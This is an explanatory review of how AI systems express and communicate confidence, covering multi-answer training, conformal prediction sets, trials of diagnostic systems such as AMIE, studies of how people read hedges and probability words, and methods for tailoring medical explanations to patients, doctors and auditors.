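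The reward in this version of the training may also contribute, since it is the same whether a right answer comes first or third, though Puri and colleagues found that the model usually puts its most likely answer first. Among models trained to state confidence, the drop was larger, from 55% to 43%. On HotpotQA, the first answer was right 19% of the time with either kind of correctness training.

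The large gain on programming calls for some caution because it is measured against a weak baseline. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B's first program was right 34% of the time when the prompt asked for three, compared with 29% after single-answer training.

The programs also vary less than the number of distinct answers would imply, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax differs. In their example, the programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths. The second counts digits by repeated division and would wrongly report that 0 and 5 have different numbers of digits.

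A doctor who will act on one diagnosis may prefer the single-answer model, while a doctor choosing which tests to order may benefit more from the other model's extra correct answers. Running both models once would take about 1,070 tokens per patient, which is less than sampling the single-answer model three times.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Multi-Answer RL always returns K answers, however uncertain the case. Conformal prediction lets the number vary and guarantees how often the set of answers will contain the right one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which requires a model that gives each possible answer a probability and a sample of past cases with known answers.

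Suppose a clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time, and has nine past patients. For each of them, it looks up the probability the model gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be right:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25, 0.10

Each patient's score is 1 minus this probability, so a high score means the model did badly. With n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest score. The brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.75. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

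For the patient with tuberculosis at 0.40 and the other two diseases at 0.30 each, the set would include all three. For a patient with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would include only the first diagnosis. If the model gave five diseases 0.20 each, the set would be empty, and a doctor would have to interpret that as an inconclusive result.

The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the nine past ones. If he does, the score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It has an 8/10 probability of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

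Nine patients are too few for a much stricter guarantee. At 90%, the threshold is the ninth score, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10. At 95%, the threshold would be the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible diagnosis.

The 80% is an average over patients and over the samples of past cases the clinic might have drawn. Suppose 90% of patients have common diseases and their sets contain the right diagnosis 86% of the time, while the other 10% have rare diseases and their sets contain it 26% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.80, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for patients with rare diseases usually omit the right diagnosis. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the rate may also be below 80% among cases with large sets, where a doctor most needs help. The threshold may also fail if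 the clinic uses it on a different population, as Brom's thresholds did in other languages.

### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether such sets help people make decisions. They randomly assigned each of 450 paid participants one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. They also randomly assigned each participant to receive no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

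Participants shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than those shown three fixed answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group. The sets did not consistently make people faster. Accuracy may have improved because a conformal set's size indicates how uncertain the model is, or because the sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, which left participants fewer wrong options to choose from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

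On the emotion task, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. They couldn't tell which answer was first, because the experimenters deliberately withheld the order of the answers and their probabilities. Copying the first answer would also have been better on the task with names, but on the photographs people beat the model with any kind of help or none. On kinds of object that the model recognised badly, participants with help did worse than those without. All the participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, so the results may not apply to doctors.

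*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose a 90% set contains tuberculosis and pneumonia. Tuberculosis might have a probability of 0.85 and pneumonia 0.05, or both might have 0.45, and the doctor could reasonably choose a different treatment in each case. She could work out the expected result of each treatment from calibrated probabilities, but not from the set alone.

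### AMIE's ranked diagnoses

Doctors already use ranked lists of possible diagnoses, called differential diagnoses. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that produces them. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports a trial on 302 difficult cases from published case reports. Two clinicians read each case and first wrote a list without help. One of them, chosen at random, could then use search engines and standard medical resources, while the other could also use AMIE.

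The right diagnosis was among the first ten entries in 51.7% of the lists clinicians wrote with AMIE and 44.4% of those they wrote with search. The figure was 59.1% for AMIE alone and 33.6% for clinicians without any help. Clinicians using AMIE did better than other clinicians but worse than AMIE alone, so they must sometimes have left out a right diagnosis that AMIE had listed.

Longer lists have an advantage in such comparisons because each extra entry is another chance to be right. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE was more accurate than primary care doctors over 159 scenarios, but the doctors did not always list ten diagnoses and averaged only 5.4. List length can't explain the whole difference, since AMIE was also more accurate when only the first diagnosis counted.

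Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE in a Boston clinic. AMIE questioned 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then presented possible diagnoses. Each patient's doctor received a summary and the full transcript, including the possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined each final diagnosis from the patient's records.

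Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%. Cutting the lists to three would have removed the diagnosis for 15 patients. Evaluators compared AMIE's lists with the doctors' without knowing who had written them, after both were cut to the same length, and found no significant difference in quality.

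These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test, and the doctor may have read AMIE's list before making it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases. The doctors' own lists may also have drawn on AMIE's, so the lists being compared may not be independent. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients got better diagnoses because of AMIE. Of the doctors who had read the material and returned a survey, 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

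AMIE's internal probabilities gave little warning when it was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues extracted AMIE's working list after each turn of the conversation and found that its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not the final list was right. In *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication in that journal in October.

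A newer Google system, *SymptomAI* (2026), reached far more people. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 participants described their symptoms to one of five versions, assigned at random. For the 517 who reported a clinician's diagnosis, a panel compared SymptomAI's list with lists from other clinicians who had read the same conversation. The odds of SymptomAI's list being accurate were 2.56 times those of the clinicians' lists. If the clinicians' lists were accurate 50% of the time, for example, SymptomAI's would be accurate 72% of the time. However, the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and the participants reported the reference diagnoses themselves.

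The versions that conducted a full interview before suggesting a diagnosis did substantially better than those that let the user direct the conversation. The quality of a list therefore depends on what the system asks as well as how it ranks the answers.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found recent models highly accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at producing differentials, the lists of possible diagnoses. This doesn't contradict the AMIE results, because a list can contain the right diagnosis and still be a poor differential if it leaves out other diseases that a doctor should rule out.

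### Unlikely but dangerous answers

A list sorted by probability can leave out a disease that is unlikely but would do great harm if the doctor missed it. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the list has room for three diagnoses. The table gives an invented probability for each disease and the harm of missing it. Other diseases account for the remaining 0.03.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Harm if missed | Expected harm |
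|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 20 | 6 |
| Acid reflux | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Heart attack | 0.05 | 500 | 25 |

Listing the three most likely diagnoses leaves out the heart attack, with an expected harm of 25, compared with 0.12 for listing the three with the highest expected harm, which leaves out acid reflux. The exact numbers matter little here, because the heart attack would still rank second in expected harm if the harm of missing it were 50 instead of 500.

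The objection holds for short lists but not for probabilities. If a test for a heart attack has a burden of 2 on the same scale as the harm of 500, and reliably prevents that harm, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a heart attack is above 2/500, or 0.4%. A doctor can make that comparison only if she sees the probability of 0.05. The same rule keeps her from testing for every frightening disease, since one with the same harm and a probability of 0.001 has an expected harm of 0.5, less than the burden of the test.

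If the list were sorted by expected harm instead, a patient who saw "heart attack" at the top would probably think it was the most likely diagnosis. The harms also depend on the patient and the available treatments, so a developer can't set them in advance for everyone. It seems better to choose the entries by expected harm but show each one's probability, perhaps with the dangerous diseases in a separate group.

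Multi-Answer RL, as Puri and colleagues designed it, would train a model to leave out the heart attack. With K = 3, acid reflux adds 0.085 to the expected reward and a heart attack only 0.034, because every right answer counts the same. For their 61-year-old patient, the reference list included a possible heart attack but the model's three answers did not, although its first answer, pulmonary embolism, is also dangerous.

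A developer could change this by giving extra reward for correctly naming a dangerous disease while leaving the Brier score unchanged. If a heart attack counted ten times as much as acid reflux, listing it would add 0.48, so it would belong on the list. The model would still do best by stating a confidence of 0.05, since the weight affects only which answers it should choose.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If 5% of patients are having heart attacks, it could leave that diagnosis out of every set and still meet a 95% guarantee. The clinic could set a separate threshold using only past patients who had heart attacks, so that the guarantee applied to them. Guaranteeing that it misses at most 1% of heart attacks would require at least 99 such patients, and a single clinic may never have that many patients with a rarer disease.

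The trials of AI systems offer limited reassurance on this point. Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, another 2026 system, did well in a simulation study in which doctors played the patients. But experienced physicians were still better, particularly at spotting critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

In the Boston study, the physicians watching AMIE's conversations never had to stop one for safety. But clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and with 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%.

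## How people read stated confidence

Readers form their own estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. This reader confidence can differ from the system's stated confidence, and it has more influence on what readers do next. Evaluators can score reader confidence for calibration and discrimination, just as they score a model's confidence.

Readers can misjudge how reliable a system's answers are even when the system is calibrated. The calibrated model described earlier stated 0.7 for half its answers and 0.6 for the rest, and was right 65% of the time overall. If a chatbot replaces both numbers with "likely", and readers take that to mean 0.85, their ECE is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. Their AUROC is 0.5, because they can't tell the two groups of answers apart. Teaching them that "likely" means 0.65 would reduce their ECE to 0 but leave their AUROC at 0.5.

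### What people believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured reader confidence with 301 participants in the United States. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities for the exam questions and from P(True) for the trivia.

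In the first experiment, participants read the explanations the models wrote by default. In the second, the researchers prompted the models to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 0.65 and of "sure" explanations when it was above 0.75.

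| Confidence measured | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | PaLM 2 ECE | PaLM 2 AUROC | GPT-4o ECE | GPT-4o AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Readers', default wording | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Readers', matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Readers given default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they were clearly overconfident on the exam questions. On the trivia questions, their calibration was nearly as good as GPT-4o's, but the difference in AUROC was the largest of the three. Measuring calibration alone would therefore have missed most of the problem.

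The choice of questions explains some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 63% of those questions correctly, compared with 85% in a larger sample, so a participant who knew the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 points. But the questions chosen for PaLM 2 were about as hard for it as the full exam set, and participants who read its answers had the highest expected calibration error.

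Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. Both scores are low partly because the models had to sound sure or unsure regardless of their actual confidence.

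Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures for all three models. The improvement is probably a little exaggerated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. Across all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an average ECE of 0.20 and an average AUROC of 0.65, still better than with default wording. On the other hand, no participant used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence, and someone who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

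The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct. A developer who makes a model express doubt this way may get invented reasons for it.

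Participants' better estimates did not improve their own answers to the exam questions. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they rarely knew a better one. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the answer up or asked someone.

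### Hedges in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges in an experiment where 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

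| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy compared with no hedges. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Accuracy seems to have improved partly because hedges prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Participants without AI were the most accurate, and nearly all of them searched.

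The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. Hedges still helped overall because the AI was wrong half the time, which made extra caution useful. With general hedges, participants' accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong. If the effects were the same for a system that is right 90% of the time, a random general hedge would reduce accuracy by 0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2, or about 9 percentage points. A first-person hedge would reduce it by about 2.5 points. An accurate system therefore needs hedges that appear mainly on its wrong answers.

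First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. Most participants who saw hedges took them to mean that the system had trouble with the question, but a few suspected that it was protecting itself from blame or trying to seem human.

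### When a score changes trust but not decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a well-calibrated numerical score. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to replace it with a model's. Some saw how often the model's predictions were correct for similar individuals, such as 7 times out of 10.

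When participants could not see the model's confidence score, they chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. With the score shown, they chose the prediction much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated with the score, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

This happened because the model was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence (75% compared with 65% overall). A confidence score helps someone decide when to follow the system only if she is more accurate than it on some cases and less accurate on others. Suppose a system is right on 90% of the half of its cases where its confidence is high and 50% of the other half, while a doctor is right on 70% of both. Each alone is right 70% of the time, but a doctor who follows the system only when its confidence is high would be right 80%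 of the time. If she were instead right on 85% of the first half and 45% of the second, she would do best by following the system whatever its confidence.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a survey in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI model appeared more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if people underrate a model that is better than they are. But the same exaggerated confidence would lead them to follow the model in cases where their own judgement is better.

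People may also change their opinion of a system without changing how they use it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that showed which claims in a model's answer the source papers supported. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but kept as much of its text when editing. Checking the claims took effort, and they had limited time.

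More detailed displays of confidence can also have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Showing it for each relation between items in the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead. Showing it for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers.

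### What readers think "confidence" means

People can misread even a clear number if they don't know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

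These differences matter for a long answer. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, the reader should expect no errors 85% of the time. If 85% is the share of statements that are right, an answer with 20 statements would contain three errors.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They were more likely to look for information online or read the sources.

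Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with matching wording, or nothing. Showing confidence or sources had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of what was shown with them.

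Even when people already know whether an answer is right, its stated confidence can help them decide how much to trust the chatbot's next answer. A chatbot that gave a wrong answer at 30% confidence deserves more trust afterwards than one that gave it at 85%. People who see only one conversation have little chance to learn this, although one interviewee said he would probably stop using AI after a confident wrong answer.

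### How likely is "likely"?

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and people disagree widely about what the words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked people in Scotland what "likely" meant in an avalanche warning. The public's estimates ranged from below 10% to 100%, but on average they gave "possible", "likely" and "very likely" different values, so the words carry some information. Professional forecasters also varied widely. Ten of the 19 took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100.

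*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that people differ in what they mean by words such as "likely", though each person uses them fairly consistently. Other studies found that the meaning also depends on context, including how common the event is. A forecaster may call a 10% chance of an avalanche "likely" because avalanches are normally much rarer than that.

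Some organisations try to solve this with fixed scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO's intelligence services.

| Scale | "Likely" | Stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", more than 90% |

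A climate scientist can correctly call a 95% chance "likely" because the IPCC's ranges overlap, but EFSA's scale doesn't allow this. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that American intelligence agencies use their own scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

Readers do not reliably follow these scales. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people often interpreted the IPCC's terms differently from how its table defines them. Giving them the table helped only slightly. They tended to read terms for high probabilities as meaning lower probabilities than intended, and terms for low probabilities as meaning higher ones. Designers of a chatbot that uses a fixed scale should therefore not assume that users know the scale or will look it up.

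Language models may not use probability words as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models interpreted these words broadly as people do, though the models' own beliefs about a statement distorted the numbers they gave. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that the numbers models assign to these words differ substantially from people's. Its method, VOCAL, assigns each phrase a probability based on how often the model's answers are right when it uses that phrase. If answers a model calls "very likely" are right 60% of the time, the phrase should count as about 0.60 for that model. Developers can use that number, but a user who sees only "very likely" will still assume a higher probability.

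### Formats for patients and specialists

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) covers the preferences of 12 groups of laypeople. In 10 of them, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Many doctors seem to assume that patients, unlike specialists, want words rather than percentages. In a survey cited in the review, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests with patients.

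The review also shows that words can badly misinform patients. When studies asked people to put a number on such words, the average for "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across studies, and the average for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, with a combined estimate of 10%. On European drug labels, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, so a typical patient overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. Suppose a drug's benefit is worth 1 and a rare side effect does harm of 100. If the risk is 0.05%, the expected harm is 0.05 and the drug is worth taking. But a patient who believes the risk is 10% would calculate an expected harm of 10 and sensibly refuse.

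People who prefer numbers may still misunderstand them, and Andreadis and colleagues note that many patients have difficulty with numerical information. Natural frequencies may help. Instead of giving a 40% chance of tuberculosis, a system can report that 4 out of 10 patients with these symptoms have it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used this format because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

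A frequency also has to name the group it counts, which can prevent some of the misreadings in the interviews. "Of 100 answers given with this confidence, about 85 are right" is harder to mistake for a claim that 85% of the text is accurate. It also shows that the number is about the system's answers, whereas "4 out of 10 patients" is about the disease.

Colours are easy to notice, but as with words, someone has to choose where one ends and the next begins. If green means high confidence and red means low, an answer at 0.69 may be red and one at 0.71 green. A colour-blind reader may not see the difference. Colour is more useful for drawing attention to a number than for replacing it.

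Doctors and patients probably differ more in which probabilities they need than in whether they need numbers. A doctor deciding whether to test for a heart attack has to distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance, as in the earlier example, although both are "unlikely". A patient deciding whether to have the test may need only the 5% figure and an explanation of what the test involves.

### Should a system always show a number?

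Words for confidence hide differences that affect decisions, as in the heart attack example, and they are also hard to check. Anyone with enough answers that a system has labelled 0.7 can check whether 70% of them are right, but there is no fixed standard for checking answers labelled "likely" unless the word is defined.

One objection is that a number looks more exact than it is. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed precise, though some found the numbers vague without an explanation of where they came from. The precision can be entirely false, as with the small vision model that gave a confidence of about 0.87 for both clear and nearly black photographs. That number would have misled users more than no number would.

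Rounding solves part of this problem. If a developer has checked 100 answers given with 0.7 confidence, and 70 were right, the true rate could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower. "About 7 in 10" reflects this uncertainty better than "71.3%", and rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score of a calibrated answer. By comparison, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 0.85 when the true figure is 0.65 adds 0.04. Very small probabilities need finer rounding, because rounding to the nearest tenth could turn a 5% chance of a heart attack into zero.

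Rounding does not correct a wrong number. Replacing the number with "very likely" is no safer, because readers will still act on it and nobody can easily tell that it was wrong. If a developer has not tested a system's confidence on similar questions, it seems better to tell users so than to hide the problem with vague wording.

The evidence supports the claim that numbers often fail to improve decisions, but not the other objection, that people ignore them. Participants in the income experiment responded to the score, but it did not make their final predictions more accurate. Still, a number takes up little space and is easy to skip, and readers who need it cannot work it out from "likely". This favours showing a number with a word beside it whenever someone has checked the system's calibration, even if many readers look only at the word.

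## Explaining one answer to different audiences

A patient, a doctor and an auditor checking the system will usually have different questions about the same diagnosis. Audience tailoring means changing an explanation's wording, level of detail, choice or order of points, or the question it answers, to suit the reader. It should not change the answer, the confidence in it or the deciding reasons, which are those without which the system would have given a different answer or a clearly different confidence.

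Suppose a patient has a fever and a bloody cough, and a system estimates the probability of tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30, bronchitis at 0.20 and something else at 0.10. According to his record, he lives with his brother, who had tuberculosis last year. Without that entry, the system would have ranked pneumonia first, so the brother's illness is a deciding reason.

| Reader | Question | Explanation |
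|---|---|---|
| Patient | What does this mean for me? | You may have tuberculosis, a lung infection that can spread to other people. About 4 in 10 patients like you have it. We suspect it mainly because your brother had it. Please stay at home until we have tested what you cough up. |
| Doctor | What should I test for? | Tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30, bronchitis 0.20, other 0.10. Fever and haemoptysis fit all three. Household contact puts tuberculosis first. Sputum testing would help to confirm or exclude it. |
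| Auditor | Did the system work properly? | The system gave tuberculosis 0.40. With the household contact deleted from the record, it gave pneumonia 0.42 and tuberculosis 0.15. Of 200 earlier diagnoses given at about 0.40, 78 were correct. |

The patient's version leaves out pneumonia and bronchitis, but it still tells him which disease the system ranks first and how likely it is. "You have a chest infection and need a test" would be even easier to read, but he might then visit an elderly relative without realizing he could infect them with tuberculosis. "You probably have tuberculosis" would overstate the system's confidence, since 0.40 is less than an even chance.

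Leaving out the brother would be a less obvious mistake, because the diagnosis and the number would stay the same. But the patient may know that his brother's doctors later ruled out tuberculosis. He can correct the record only if he learns from the explanation that his brother's case matters.

A developer could check the three versions by asking readers what the system's answer was, how likely it was to be right, and which fact would change it. The versions can be worded entirely differently, but if the patient and the doctor answer these questions differently, at least one version has misinformed its reader.

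### Wallis and Shortliffe's program

Wallis and Shortliffe's 1982 program uses a method simple enough to work through by hand. It stores medical knowledge as a network of concepts, linked by rules such as "high blood calcium raises the calcium in urine". Its builders give each concept one score for complexity (how advanced it is) and another for importance (how much it matters to the overall account).

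The user states an expertise level from 1 to 10. The program adds 2 to get the detail level, and adds another 2 if the user asks for more detail. To explain how one thing causes another, it then goes through these steps:

1. Find the chain of concepts that links the cause to the effect, and keep both ends.
2. Keep every concept whose complexity lies between the expertise level and the detail level, including the limits.
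3. Keep any other concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the expertise level.
4. Drop the rest, and bridge each gap with a statement that links the concepts on either side.

The lower limit keeps the program from telling users what they already know, and the upper limit keeps it from burying them in detail.

Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is how overactive parathyroid glands (hyperparathyroidism) cause kidney stones. The glands raise the level of a signalling molecule called cyclic AMP. This makes osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, more active. The bone releases calcium into the blood, and some of it passes into the urine, where stones can form. The table shows the four steps applied to the whole chain at three settings.

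| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Range 3–5 | Range 3–7 | Range 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Raised cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | | | Kept |
| More active osteoclasts | 8 | 1 | | | Kept |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Kept | |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Kept | Kept | |
| More calcium in urine | 7 | 4 | | Kept | Kept |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
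| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

With a range of 3–5, the program explains that overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. If the same user asks for more detail, the range becomes 3–7 and the explanation also includes bone breakdown and calcium in the urine.

At expertise levels 7–9, the explanation goes from the glands through cyclic AMP and osteoclasts to calcium in the urine, without mentioning high blood calcium. The expert presumably knows about that step, but without it the explanation doesn't show how osteoclasts lead to calcium in the urine. This gap doesn't appear in the paper's dialogue because the user at expertise 7 asks only how the glands increase bone breakdown, and the only intermediate steps in the program's answer are cyclic AMP and osteoclasts.

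Wallis and Shortliffe added the importance score to prevent such gaps. For a user with expertise 6, the complexity range is 6–8, so high blood calcium is too simple to qualify. The program still includes it because its importance, 8, is exactly 2 points above the user's level. If the user rates himself 7 instead, the program leaves it out. The outcome therefore depends heavily on users' self-ratings, which the program cannot check.

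A rule can also be harder to understand than the concepts it connects. In that case, the program adds a short text that its builders wrote in advance to explain how the connection works.

The program selects every version of the explanation from the same stored chain. The beginner's and expert's versions can't contradict each other, because each bridging statement only shortens a path already in the network. Like MYCIN's rule citations, the explanations describe knowledge the program actually uses.

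A shorter explanation can still mislead readers about confidence. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the program passes certainty factors along a chain. The stored factors from high blood calcium to kidney stones are 0.9, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them, as MYCIN did, gives 0.45. The short explanation leaves out this figure, which would have added very little text, and reads as though one simply causes the other.

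The program does better when it explains an inference from an effect back to its cause, because it can tell the user that the conclusion is uncertain and what else could be true. One of its rules infers haemolysis, the early destruction of a fetus's red blood cells, from raised bilirubin in the fluid around the fetus. When the user asks why, the program explains that haemolysis raises bilirubin and how, then adds that the reverse inference is less certain because the mother's blood can also raise bilirubin if it gets into the fluid.

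This approach takes a good deal of manual work, because the builders have to enter every link and choose both scores, and the right importance varies by topic. Wallis and Shortliffe note that the details of hormone biochemistry matter little for understanding hormone disorders, while equally complex biochemistry is essential for understanding diseases in which the body can't store sugar properly. They also recognised that a single expertise level is crude, since a user can be an expert in one area and a beginner in another. They suggested that a program might keep separate levels and revise them when a user asked about something it had assumed the user knew, but their experiments did not concentrate on this.

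### Reading level and missing facts

A language model needs none of these scores. A user can ask for an explanation "for a twelve-year-old" or "for a lung specialist" and get it in seconds, on nearly any subject. But the model generates each explanation afresh instead of selecting from a stored chain, so the version for the patient might cite his brother while the version for the doctor cites the patient's age. Asking the model to rewrite one explanation for several readers leaves less room for such differences, although it can still add or drop something each time.

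The easiest property to measure is reading level. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common measure for English, estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The text "You may have tuberculosis. We will do more tests." has nine words, two sentences and 13 syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 3.2. "You have a chest infection. We will do more tests." has ten words, two sentences and 12 syllables, for a grade of 0.5. The second text scores as easier because it leaves out the diagnosis, yet a developer who selected explanations by reading level alone would prefer it.

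Evaluators therefore also need to check whether the rewritten text keeps the facts. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language and Format*, Zaretsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 of the summaries that hospitals prepare when patients go home. The average reading level fell from about 11th grade to 6th. Two physicians reviewed each rewritten summary, and 18 of the 100 reviews raised a safety concern. Most of these concerns were about omissions, but the physicians also found some false statements. Both physicians may have raised concerns about the same summary, so the 18 reviews cover between 9 and 18 of the 50 summaries.

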